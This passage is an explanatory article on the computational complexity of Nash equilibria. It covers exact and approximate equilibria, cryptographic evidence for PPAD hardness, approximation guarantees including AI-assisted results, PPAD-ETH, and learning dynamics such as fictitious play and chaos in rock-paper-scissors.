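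### Exact equilibria and irrational probabilities

The theorem also covers exact equilibria in two-player games with rational payoffs, because the linear equations and inequalities that determine the probabilities always have a rational solution of manageable length.

With three players, payoffs involve products of two opponents' probabilities, so the equations are no longer linear. For example, one gate can copy a player's number x, another can multiply x by the copy, and a comparator can output 1 if x² is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. If the comparator's output feeds back into x, the only consistent value is 1/√2, or about 0.707. Daskalakis and colleagues used the same kind of loop to make an equilibrium probability equal to a root of any polynomial that is negative at 0 and positive at 1. Their reduction from many players to three preserves such exact equilibria.

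A game with three or more players may have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, whose digits never end. PPAD covers only problems whose answers have a finite description of reasonable length, so the PPAD results for these games concern approximate equilibria. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for the exact problem. Each problem in FIXP asks for an exact fixed point of a continuous map computed by a circuit that uses ordinary arithmetic and rational constants. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. They also proved that FIXP shrinks to PPAD if the circuits can use only piecewise-linear operations, such as adding, multiplying by constants and taking the larger of two numbers. This matches the two-player case, where finding an exact equilibrium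 is PPAD-complete.

Exact equilibria are also this hard to find in some markets where software does the bidding. Shimizu (2026), in *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions*, studied three such markets. In one, each advertiser has fixed bids and a budget, and its software controls spending by choosing the probability of taking part in the auctions. At equilibrium, no advertiser's expected spending exceeds its budget, and any advertiser with money left over always takes part. Finding the exact probabilities is FIXP-complete, even when at most three advertisers bid on each item. Auction rules do not directly multiply numbers, so Shimizu showed that a gate computing 1/(1 + x) can supply the nonlinearity, and built this gate from budgets and bids. Earlier work had shown that finding approximate equilibria in this market is PPAD-complete.

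### What the theorem says and does not say

The theorem concerns the worst case. If PPAD contains a hard problem, no polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium of every game. Most games could still be easy, and an algorithm could be fast on every game that anyone plays. The games in the proof are networks of gates that run a circuit, and they do not look much like auctions or price wars.

The theorem is also conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD contains a hard problem. Such a proof would settle the most famous open question in computer science, which is whether P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be solved quickly. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in PPAD, so if P = NP, then PPAD is easy too. (The 2026 algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is nowhere near polynomial time, so it does not show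 that PPAD is easy.) But PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP, so the assumption that PPAD is hard is stronger than P ≠ NP and needs its own evidence.

Researchers have tried for decades to find fast algorithms for computing equilibria and Brouwer fixed points, and have failed. The reduction shows that these were attempts at the same problem, so both failures are some evidence that no fast algorithm exists. There is also a proof that methods can take exponential time if they can only evaluate a Brouwer map at chosen points. This is weaker evidence, because an algorithm that receives a game can inspect the whole payoff table.

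### Evidence from cryptography

In *Revisiting the Cryptographic Hardness of Finding a Nash Equilibrium*, Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan (2015) use cryptography because problems in PPAD are very unlikely to be NP-hard. Cryptography relies on problems that people have tried hard to solve.

The proof turns a slow computation into a path. The computation repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by N. Starting from 2 with N = 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use the factors to calculate the millionth result, which is 9, without squaring a million times. If N is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows a way that is substantially faster than doing the squarings one after another. The iterated squaring assumption is that no such way exists.

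The successive results form a path with a known start and an end that takes a long time to reach, but they do not yet make a hard End-of-the-Line problem, because a solver could start squaring from any number and find the endpoint of an irrelevant path. To prevent this, cryptographers attach to each result a short proof that it is correct for that number of steps, and exclude every node whose proof fails. End-of-the-Line also requires a way to step backwards, and squaring is hard to undo, so each node stores a few earlier results as checkpoints, from which the circuits can reconstruct the previous node.

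Many of these short proofs use the Fiat–Shamir method. In an interactive proof, a verifier sends random challenges that someone trying to prove a false statement will almost certainly fail. Fiat–Shamir replaces the verifier with a hash function, a program that scrambles its input, and computes each challenge by hashing the messages so far. This removes the interaction, but the proof is sound only if a cheating prover cannot find messages that produce challenges they can answer. Some results assume this, while others derive it from the assumed hardness of a standard cryptographic problem such as learning with errors.

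Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of solving a system of linear equations modulo a fixed number when each equation contains a small random error. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. In the table below, "polynomially hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem, and "subexponentially hard" is a stronger assumption that also rules out somewhat slower algorithms. The table draws on *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026).

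| Year | Assumptions that make PPAD hard |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Strong forms of program obfuscation and one-way functions |
| 2019 | Fiat–Shamir is sound for a certain proof system, and counting the solutions of logical formulas is hard |
| 2019–2020 | Iterated squaring is slow, and Fiat–Shamir is sound |
| 2021 | LWE is subexponentially hard |
| 2022 | LWE is polynomially hard, and iterated squaring is slow |
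| 2023 | The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is subexponentially hard |
| 2025 | LWE is polynomially hard, and some computations with limited memory are hard on average |
| 2026 | Short Integer Solution, a problem about lattices, is hard |

The obfuscation in the first row scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Garg and colleagues showed that a weaker form of it is enough. The Diffie–Hellman problem comes from a widely used method for agreeing on secret keys. The 2025 result is from *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, by Chen, Freitag and colleagues. A SNARG is a short proof that a computation was done correctly.

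These are all average-case results. Random numbers or random equations produce random End-of-the-Line problems, and the reduction turns each problem into a game. If the assumptions hold, there is a procedure for generating random games that no fast algorithm can reliably solve. This is more than the worst-case theorem provides, though the games are just as artificial. The results in the table also apply when the graph is a single path, so the difficulty does not come from having many paths.

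Arka Rai Choudhuri proved the 2026 result on Short Integer Solution, or SIS. The problem is to find a list of small whole numbers, not all zero, that solves a random system of linear equations with remainders. Finding a solution with large numbers is easy. Like an equilibrium, a solution is guaranteed to exist if the size limit is generous enough, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved that solving random instances of SIS is at least as hard as approximately solving the worst instances of certain lattice problems. *A Gentle Introduction to Blind signatures* (2025) notes that LWE has a similar guarantee of hardness but can also be used to build public-key encryption. Choudhuri's result does not rely on public-key encryption, so PPAD could be hard even if all such encryption turned out to be insecure. To apply the result to another fixed-point problem, Batziou and colleagues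 must also assume that a certain search for a planted solution takes exponential time.

Any of these assumptions could be false. Large quantum computers would break iterated squaring and Diffie–Hellman because they could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly. But a polynomial-time algorithm for equilibria would contradict every row of the table. It would show that neither LWE nor Diffie–Hellman is subexponentially hard, although the two problems come from different areas of mathematics. The evidence for hardness is therefore much stronger than it would be if it rested on a single assumption.

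*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) proves average-case hardness without assuming that any particular problem is hard. It assumes instead that everyone can consult the same random function, one query at a time. It then shows that, for some randomly generated PPAD problems, any solver that makes only polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success. An actual hash function has code that a solver can analyse, and the paper leaves open whether standard assumptions can replace the random function. It is also unknown whether PPAD is hard if one-way functions exist, the weakest assumption on which most of cryptography can rest.

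## How close to equilibrium a fast algorithm can get

The hardness results for two-player games apply when ε shrinks as the game grows. If ε stays fixed at, say, 0.1, a much faster method exists, though it takes slightly more than polynomial time. Polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only rough approximations, and the guarantees get worse as the number of players grows.

### Sampling from an equilibrium

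In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium with a very short description. They started with any exact equilibrium of a game with n actions per player, drew k actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, and had each player choose with equal probability among its own k draws, counting repeats. Making these draws requires already knowing the equilibrium, but the proof only has to show that some draw gives an approximate equilibrium.

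Against the column player's true strategy, each of the row player's actions has a certain average payoff. Against the sampled strategy, its payoff is the average of k random numbers between 0 and 1 with that same mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, such an average misses its mean by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2). The two players have 2n actions between them, so the probability of even one miss is at most 4n·e^(−kε²/2). This is below 1 whenever

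k > 2 ln(4n)/ε²,

so at least one draw must have no misses. In that draw, every action a player uses comes from its equilibrium strategy, where it was a best response. Its payoff has fallen by at most ε/2 and no rival action's payoff has risen by more than ε/2, so neither player can gain more than ε by changing.

If each player has 100 actions and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 1,199 samples per player. With a million actions each, it gives 3,041. Halving ε quadruples both figures.

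An analyst can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by checking every possible pair of samples. There are at most n²ᵏ pairs, and because k is proportional to log n, the exponent grows slowly as the game gets larger. Computer scientists call this running time quasipolynomial. The table compares a typical quasipolynomial function with a polynomial and an exponential one.

| n | n³ | n to the power log₂ n | 2ⁿ |
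|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹²⁰ | 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰ |

The method is still impractical. For 100 actions and an ε of 0.1, there are about 10³⁰⁰ pairs of samples to try, compared with 10⁶⁰ pairs of action sets if an analyst searched those instead. Sampling is faster only in much larger games, where both methods would take far too long. Its importance is theoretical, because it shows that the problem is probably easier with a fixed ε than with a tiny one.

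Tomás Feder, Hamid Nazerzadeh and Amin Saberi showed that the logarithm is also unavoidable for an ε below 1/2. Suppose a coin flip decides which player wins in each cell of a large table. If both players use somewhat fewer than log₂ n actions, each almost certainly has an action that wins against every action the other uses. Only one player wins each time, so one of them wins at most half the time and could gain at least 1/2 by switching to the action that always wins.

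### What polynomial-time algorithms guarantee

In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Christos Papadimitriou described a three-step method for finding a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/2 by changing strategy. The row player picks any action. The column player picks a best response to it. The row player then finds a best response to the column player's action and plays it half the time, playing its own first action the other half. The row player can gain at most 1/2 because it already plays a best response half the time. The column player can also gain at most 1/2 because its action is a best response to the row player's first action, which is played half the time.

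In Matching Pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, suppose Even starts with heads. Odd's best response is tails, and Even's best response to that is also tails. The algorithm therefore has Even play heads and tails with equal probability while Odd always plays tails. Odd cannot improve, but Even wins half the time and could win every time by always playing tails. Even's gain from switching is exactly 1/2, so this algorithm cannot guarantee a smaller bound.

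Researchers soon lowered the figure to 0.382, then 0.364, then 0.3393. The last of these came from Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis, whose algorithm adjusts the strategies to reduce the larger of the two players' possible gains until no small change reduces it further. The result may still be a poor approximation, so a second stage combines the strategies found there with others that the first stage produces. Their figure stood for fifteen years, until a refinement lowered it to 1/3. Both guarantees are tight, meaning that each algorithm does perform that badly on some games, so a better guarantee would require a different algorithm.

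*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) gives an algorithm with a guarantee of about 0.30954. As with several of the earlier figures, the guarantee also includes an arbitrarily small extra amount, and the algorithm takes longer to run as that amount is reduced. Li and Li kept the descent and added new ways to mix strategies in the second stage. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Li and Li began the work after corresponding with Davit Gondauri, whose own preprint reported a guarantee 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ below 1/3. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats the special case in which both players have the same actions and payoffs.

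For three players the best guarantee is 1/2. Hanyu Li, Dongchen Li and Xiaotie Deng reached it in 2026 with LegoNE, a system in which a language model assembles algorithms from standard steps such as "find a best response" and "mix equally". A program then works out each algorithm's worst case. It keeps only the inequalities that each step guarantees, such as "this action earns at least as much as that one", and calculates the most a player could gain if those inequalities hold, so it does not need to look at every game. Li and Li explain that the size of this calculation depends on the number of steps in the algorithm, not the number of actions in the game.

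The previous guarantee for three players was 0.6. It came from a general method by Sébastien Hémon, Michel de Rougemont and Miklos Santha, which turns a guarantee of α for some number of players into 1/(2 − α) for one more, applied to the two-player guarantee of 1/3. Starting from the new guarantee of 1/2 for three players, the same method gives 2/3 for four, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. These guarantees are very weak for large groups, because any combination of strategies is a 1-Nash equilibrium.

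### What an error of 0.31 allows

Suppose Odd plays heads half the time and Even plays heads 81 per cent of the time. Odd wins half its games but could win 81 per cent by always playing tails. This is a 0.31-Nash equilibrium, but it is useless as a prediction of what competent players do, because a player in Odd's position would need only a few dozen rounds to notice how lopsided Even's strategy is.

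The scale also matters, because the best payoff in the table is set to 1 and the worst to 0. A trading agent might normally make between 0 and 10 a day but lose 90 under some disastrous combination of actions. The scale then spans 100, so a gain of 0.31 is worth 31, about three times the most the agent ever earns. Any behaviour that avoids losses therefore meets this agent's condition for an approximate equilibrium, even if it earns nothing when it could earn 10.

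These guarantees are for the worst case, and an algorithm may do much better on a particular game. They also use the looser definition of approximate equilibrium. The stricter definition requires every action a player uses to come within ε of the best one, and the guarantee that Argyrios Deligkas, Michail Fasoulakis and Evangelos Markakis published for it in 2023 is only ε = 1/2.

### Why a small fixed error still takes too long

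The usual way to show that no polynomial-time algorithm exists is to prove that the problem is PPAD-hard. For a fixed ε in two-player games, such a proof would mean that sampling could solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time, which hardly anyone expects to be possible. A lower bound here therefore needs a stronger assumption about End-of-the-Line than that it takes more than polynomial time.

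In 2016, Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein proposed an assumption called PPAD-ETH. Under this assumption, solving an End-of-the-Line problem takes about 2ᵐ steps in the worst case, where m is the length of the description of the two circuits that specify the problem. The exponent can be smaller than m by a constant factor or by a factor of a power of log m. No algorithm would then be much faster than following the path.

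Rubinstein (2016) used this in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* to show that, for some fixed ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game where each player has n actions takes nearly n to the power log n steps. This matches the running time of the sampling method, up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

The bound comes from the size of the game. An End-of-the-Line problem of length m becomes a game with roughly 2^√m actions per player. For m = 10,000 that is 2¹⁰⁰ actions, and raising this number to the power of its logarithm gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A method substantially faster than sampling would therefore solve End-of-the-Line substantially faster than is possible under PPAD-ETH. Rubinstein kept the answer recoverable at a fixed ε by using techniques from probabilistically checkable proofs, which spread information so widely that an error anywhere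 leaves traces in many places.

The theorem shows only that some such ε exists, and the proof works for very small values. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for two players when ε is between those values and 0.3095.

### Large errors with many players

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, under PPAD-ETH, no deterministic algorithm (one that makes no random choices) can achieve any fixed ε below 1 in polynomial time for every number of players. For any such ε, even 0.99, there is some number of players at which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes these algorithms quasipolynomial time.

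The result also covers weak approximate equilibria, in which a stated fraction of the players may still gain more than ε by changing strategy. With enough players, it is hard to find strategies that leave even half of them roughly satisfied.

The proof turns a hard two-player game G into a new game H with many players. Each player of H writes down a list of action pairs from G, with one pair for each of a series of rounds, and all the players submit their lists at once. A fixed procedure then filters the lists:

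1. Every list starts with the same weight. In each round, the current pairs on the lists, counted by weight, define a mixed strategy for each of the two roles in G.
2. Each pair receives a score, which is the average payoff of its two actions against those mixed strategies.
3. The filter reduces the weight of the lists with the lowest-scoring pairs until, say, a tenth of the total weight is gone.
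4. After the last round, a player earns 1 if its list never lost any weight and 0 otherwise.

After 29 rounds, less than 5 per cent of the weight is left, so whatever the players do, they earn less than 0.05 on average.

Suppose the analyst is given a 0.9-Nash equilibrium of H. The analyst runs the same filter on the players' average strategy and checks each round. If at least 80 per cent of the weight in a round is on pairs whose score is close to the best, the two mixed strategies in that round form an approximate equilibrium of G, and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, more than 20 per cent of the weight is on clearly inferior pairs. The filter needs to remove only 10 per cent, so it never removes any from the best pair.

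If every round failed, a player who listed the best pair for each round would keep its full weight and earn nearly 1. Players would therefore gain about 0.95 on average by switching to that list. But in a 0.9-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than 0.9 by switching, so at least one round must succeed. With more rounds, the argument also works when half the players are exempt from this limit, because the average gain is still at most 0.95.

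The number of players has to be large because the weights in H depend on what the others happen to draw from their mixed strategies, and with enough players these draws come close to their average. The number required makes the result a weak guide to practice. For an ε of 0.9 in H and a target of 0.5 in a two-player G, the formulas in the proof require more than 10⁷⁰ players. Rubinstein's theorem requires a much smaller target, which raises the number further. An algorithm of Patrick Briest, Paul Goldberg and Heiko Röglin guarantees an ε of 1 − 1/p for p players, so it reaches 0.9 in polynomial time for up to ten players. The theorem does not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach 0.9 for a group of fifty agents.

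The players of H also have very many actions. Itai Arieli and Babichenko showed that when each player has a fixed number of actions, an analyst can find a weak approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, by trying every combination of probabilities on a coarse grid. The table grows exponentially with the number of players, so this helps only if the full table is already available.

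Many large games have a shorter description because each player interacts with only a few others. In these graphical games, if every player has two actions and chooses each with probability 1/2, the result is always a 1/2-Nash equilibrium, because each player earns the average of the two actions' payoffs, which is at most 1/2 below the better one. Deligkas, John Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any constant ε below 1/2. The sampling method does not rule out PPAD-hardness here, so this result does not need PPAD-ETH.

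### Circuits in which some gates fail

Most of these proofs use networks of gates like those that halve or add players' numbers. Such a network is called a generalized circuit, and it may contain loops. The problem is to find numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy every gate to within ε. Setting every number to 1/2 works when ε is at least 1/2, and earlier work had shown that the problem is PPAD-hard for any fixed ε below 1/10.

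*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) closed this gap by showing that the problem is PPAD-complete for every fixed ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upwards. The algorithm starts with every number unknown and narrows down each gate's output as more is known about its inputs, until every number is 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 5/6. A proof that a game is hard by building generalized circuits out of players must therefore start from a tolerance below 1/6. Some recent proofs avoid this limit by starting from Pure-Circuit, a simpler problem whose only values are 0, 1 and "undetermined".

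A different relaxation allows some gates to fail completely. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some fixed ε and some fixed fraction of failing gates. They called this PCP-for-PPAD, after the PCP theorem, which implies that for many NP-hard problems even satisfying nearly all the conditions is hard. OpenAI gave a proof of the conjecture in a preprint dated September 2026. The proof's circuit is only slightly longer than the End-of-the-Line problem it encodes, which matters for lower bounds on running time. The proof is in a collection of AI-generated results that OpenAI introduced the following month in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An average result in the collection took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

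Given this proof, several results that had assumed the conjecture need only the assumption that PPAD itself is hard:

- Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had shown that weak approximate equilibria are hard to find in networks where each player has two actions and interacts with three others. So in a large, sparse network, it can be hard to leave even a small share of the players dissatisfied.
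- *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) concerns markets in which buyers with budgets compete for goods. Finding prices at which supply roughly meets demand and buyers get nearly the best bundles they can afford is hard at some fixed error. Hardness for a broad class of such markets would also imply the conjecture, so no proof could have avoided it.
- *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) has a similar result for a scheme that allocates items such as school places by giving people artificial money. It mentions OpenAI's proof but still states the conjecture as an assumption.
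- *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses the conjecture for one of its hardness results.

The problem can be hard only if the fraction of gates allowed to fail is small. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm that works for any fixed ε once more than a fifth of the gates may fail. It drops up to a quarter of the two-input gates, along with a few others, which splits the rest of the network into small pieces. It then solves each piece by trial and error and compares the result with two simpler assignments.

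### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and PPAD-ETH

PPAD-ETH is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that that assumption is false. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI said its models had generated its proof. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the proof is also public in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

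The refutation also applies to End-of-the-Line. Anyone can check a proposed endpoint by running the circuits, so the search for one can be written as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT is also a faster algorithm for End-of-the-Line. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a power of log n. PPAD-ETH survives because, as Deng and colleagues point out, its original wording allows for such factors, and it would be false without that allowance.

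The margin is narrow, but the conclusions about games do not depend on the exact exponent. Suppose the fastest possible algorithm for End-of-the-Line took 2^(m^0.9) steps. PPAD-ETH would be false, but Rubinstein's construction would still imply that finding an ε-equilibrium for a small fixed ε takes about n^((log n)^0.8) steps, which is more than any polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem is possible only if End-of-the-Line can be solved in about 2^√m steps or fewer, and the 2026 algorithms are much slower than that.

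The evidence that End-of-the-Line takes exponential time is thinner than the evidence that PPAD is hard at all. Cryptography supports the claim that End-of-the-Line takes more than polynomial time, but turning a cryptographic problem into a graph generally makes it much longer. Even if the original problem takes exponential time in its own length, that may be little evidence that End-of-the-Line takes more than 2^√m. People had tried for decades to beat exponential time on 3-SAT, but far fewer have tried on End-of-the-Line, so the failure to beat it there should count as only weak evidence. There is stronger evidence that finding an equilibrium is hard with tiny errors in two-player games, or with small fixed errors in large sparse networks, than with fixed errors when there are only a few players.

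## Learning rules that cycle or turn chaotic

Players who take turns switching to a best response never settle in Matching Pennies. The best-known learning rules take more of the past into account, and they lead to equilibrium in some games. In many others, the strategies circle the equilibrium, move away from it or change unpredictably, even when their averages over time converge.

### Three learning rules and regret

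In fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past actions. Each round, it treats their frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. If Odd has shown heads in six of ten rounds, Even assumes that heads has probability 0.6 and plays heads.

Multiplicative weights changes play more gradually. A player gives each action a weight and chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. After each round, the player multiplies each action's weight by a factor that depends on what the action earned or would have earned. The step size determines how strongly the weights respond to payoffs.

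The replicator equation describes what happens when the steps become very small and frequent. If an action has probability xᵢ and earns uᵢ against the opponent's current strategy, while the player earns ū on average, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

An action therefore spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the average. Biologists use the same equation for species that reproduce at different rates. It also describes people who copy successful actions, as in Weibull's account of Nash's "mass action".

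A learning rule can be judged by its regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action. If Even wins 50 rounds out of 100 and would have won 60 by always playing heads, its regret is 10 wins, or 0.1 per round. With a suitable step size, multiplicative weights keeps regret per round below √(ln n / 2T) for n actions and T rounds, whatever the opponents do. For 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 0.015. If every player's regret per round goes to zero, their joint play, averaged over rounds, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but their strategies may never settle.

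### A spiral in Matching Pennies

Suppose both players of Matching Pennies use multiplicative weights, multiplying each action's weight each round by 2 to the power of its average payoff. The weight of an action that is certain to win doubles, and the weight of one that is certain to lose halves. Even starts by playing heads with probability 0.5, and Odd with probability 0.8. Even earns 0.6 from heads and −0.6 from tails, so it multiplies the two weights by 1.52 and 0.66, which raises its probability of heads to 0.70. Odd earns 0 from either action and stays at 0.8. In the next round Odd loses on average with heads, so its probability of heads begins to fall.

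| Round | Even's probability of heads | Odd's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.997 |

By round 16 the players have gone once around the equilibrium. Even's probability is back at one half, but Odd's has risen from 0.8 to 0.997. On each later cycle, both players spend longer almost certain to play one action before they shift to the other.

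Each player's average probability of heads, however, approaches one half. Over the first 15 rounds, the average is 0.50 for Odd and 0.39 for Even. If Odd plays heads with probability q, a round multiplies Even's odds of heads by 4 to the power 2q − 1. Even's odds return to their starting value after 15 rounds, so q must have averaged one half. In later cycles the odds become more extreme, but their logarithm grows only like the square root of the number of rounds. Each player's average is therefore within about 0.02 of one half after 1,000 rounds and within about 0.007 after 10,000.

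Under the replicator equation, the same players would follow a closed loop. If p and q are Even's and Odd's probabilities of heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes, so play that starts at (0.5, 0.8) passes through (0.8, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5) before returning to its starting point. Multiplicative weights spirals outwards because each finite step slightly overshoots this loop. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) cites proofs that standard rules can cycle, diverge or become chaotic in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, a prediction of half and half therefore matches the long-run frequencies but gives the wrong probabilities for almost every round.

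In zero-sum games, the averages of fictitious play also approach equilibrium, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951. But Daskalakis and Pan showed that, with n actions per player and unfavourable tie-breaking, the error can shrink as slowly as one over the nth root of the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the error with ten actions takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. If a game has many equilibria, the averages approach the set of equilibria but may not settle on one.

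### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may fail to converge. In 1964 Shapley published an example in which each player has three actions. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Each earns 1/3 on average, for a total of 2/3.

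Suppose the players use fictitious play, start at Top and Left, and keep their current action when another is equally good. Right is the best response to Top, so the column player moves there at once. The row player stays at Top until it has seen more Rights than Lefts, then moves to Bottom. The column player moves to Centre only after it has seen more Bottoms than Tops.

| Rounds | Cell | Length of phase | Who earns 1 |
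|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top, Left | 1 | Row player |
| 2–3 | Top, Right | 2 | Column player |
| 4–7 | Bottom, Right | 4 | Row player |
| 8–14 | Bottom, Centre | 7 | Column player |
| 15–26 | Middle, Centre | 12 | Row player |
| 27–45 | Middle, Left | 19 | Column player |
| 46–74 | Top, Left | 29 | Row player |

Each phase lasts longer than the one before because new observations have to outweigh a longer record. Shapley calculated that successive phases eventually grow by a factor of 1.466, so each cycle of six phases takes about 9.9 times as long as the last. The share of rounds in which the row player has chosen Top keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent and never settles at a third.

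The players earn more this way than they would at equilibrium. In each round, exactly one of them earns 1 and the other earns 0, so their total payoff is 1 rather than 2/3. In the long run, each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at equilibrium.

Other games share this property with Shapley's game. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013), in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play*, considered two-player games whose only equilibrium uses every action. Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action changes no best response, so fictitious play unfolds as before. They proved that for every game of this kind, some such adjustment makes both players earn more from fictitious play than from the equilibrium. They also found games in which fictitious play does worse, but these appear to be rare. In the continuous-time version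 of fictitious play, regret vanishes in every two-player game, whether or not the strategies converge.

The outcome in Shapley's game depends on where play begins. If the players start at Top and Centre, they always switch at the same moment and visit only the three cells where both earn 0. The phases stop growing at three rounds, so the players' average play converges to the equilibrium, but neither player ever earns the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) found that, in a version of the game, fictitious play started from random mixed strategies came close to equilibrium about a third of the time.

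### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Cycles are predictable, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) showed in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* that learning in rock-paper-scissors can be much less regular. Their players follow the replicator equation and score 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a tie, one player gains a fixed amount and the other loses the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

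Without the tie payment, the strategies follow regular loops. Sato and colleagues report measurements for five starting points, of which three led to chaos with a payment of 0.25 and four with a payment of 0.5. Chaos means that small differences grow exponentially. In the most chaotic case, the gap between two almost identical starting points doubled in about the time it takes to complete a small loop around the equilibrium. Regular and chaotic starting points also lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance whether an arbitrary one will lead to chaos.

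Both players still earn the equilibrium payoff on average, though their payoffs swing more. Sato and colleagues argue that chaos may last longer than regular cycles among clever players. If an opponent's strategy follows a regular cycle, a player can extrapolate and exploit it, which gives the opponent a reason to learn differently. Chaotic play is much harder to exploit. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic.

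*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos in games with only two actions per player. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among agents with closely aligned interests who learn with fixed step sizes. These agents persistently fail to coordinate, their regret can stay large, and even their average performance is worse than at equilibrium.

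### How often learning fails to settle

Examples show that learning can fail to converge, but not how often it does. Several groups have estimated this by drawing payoffs at random.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies two players who each have 50 actions. The players keep a running score for each action and choose high-scoring actions more often. The parameter α sets how quickly old payoffs fade from the score, and β sets how strongly the scores affect choices. Without forgetting, the rule resembles the replicator equation. Learning usually settled when the players forgot quickly and the game was close to zero-sum. When they had long memories and their payoffs were less opposed, their strategies cycled or became chaotic. In one chaotic run, the probability of an action could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts of heavy use. Galla and Farmer compared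 their parameters with those that economists had fitted to human experiments, and concluded that real learning may well operate in or near the chaotic region, but those experiments mostly used much smaller games.

Forgetting pulls the players towards choosing all actions equally often. Their strategies can therefore settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because the players still use inferior actions.

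*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extended the model to p players. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, they calculated that play settles at a single point only if α/β is above √(e(p − 1)), with β adjusted for the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so larger groups have to forget faster to settle. Below the threshold, play is mostly chaotic when payoffs are opposed, but when they are aligned it usually settles at one of many possible points, depending on the starting strategies. Simulations with two to five players broadly agreed with the theory, but payoff tables grow so quickly with the number of players that the five-player games had only four actions per player.

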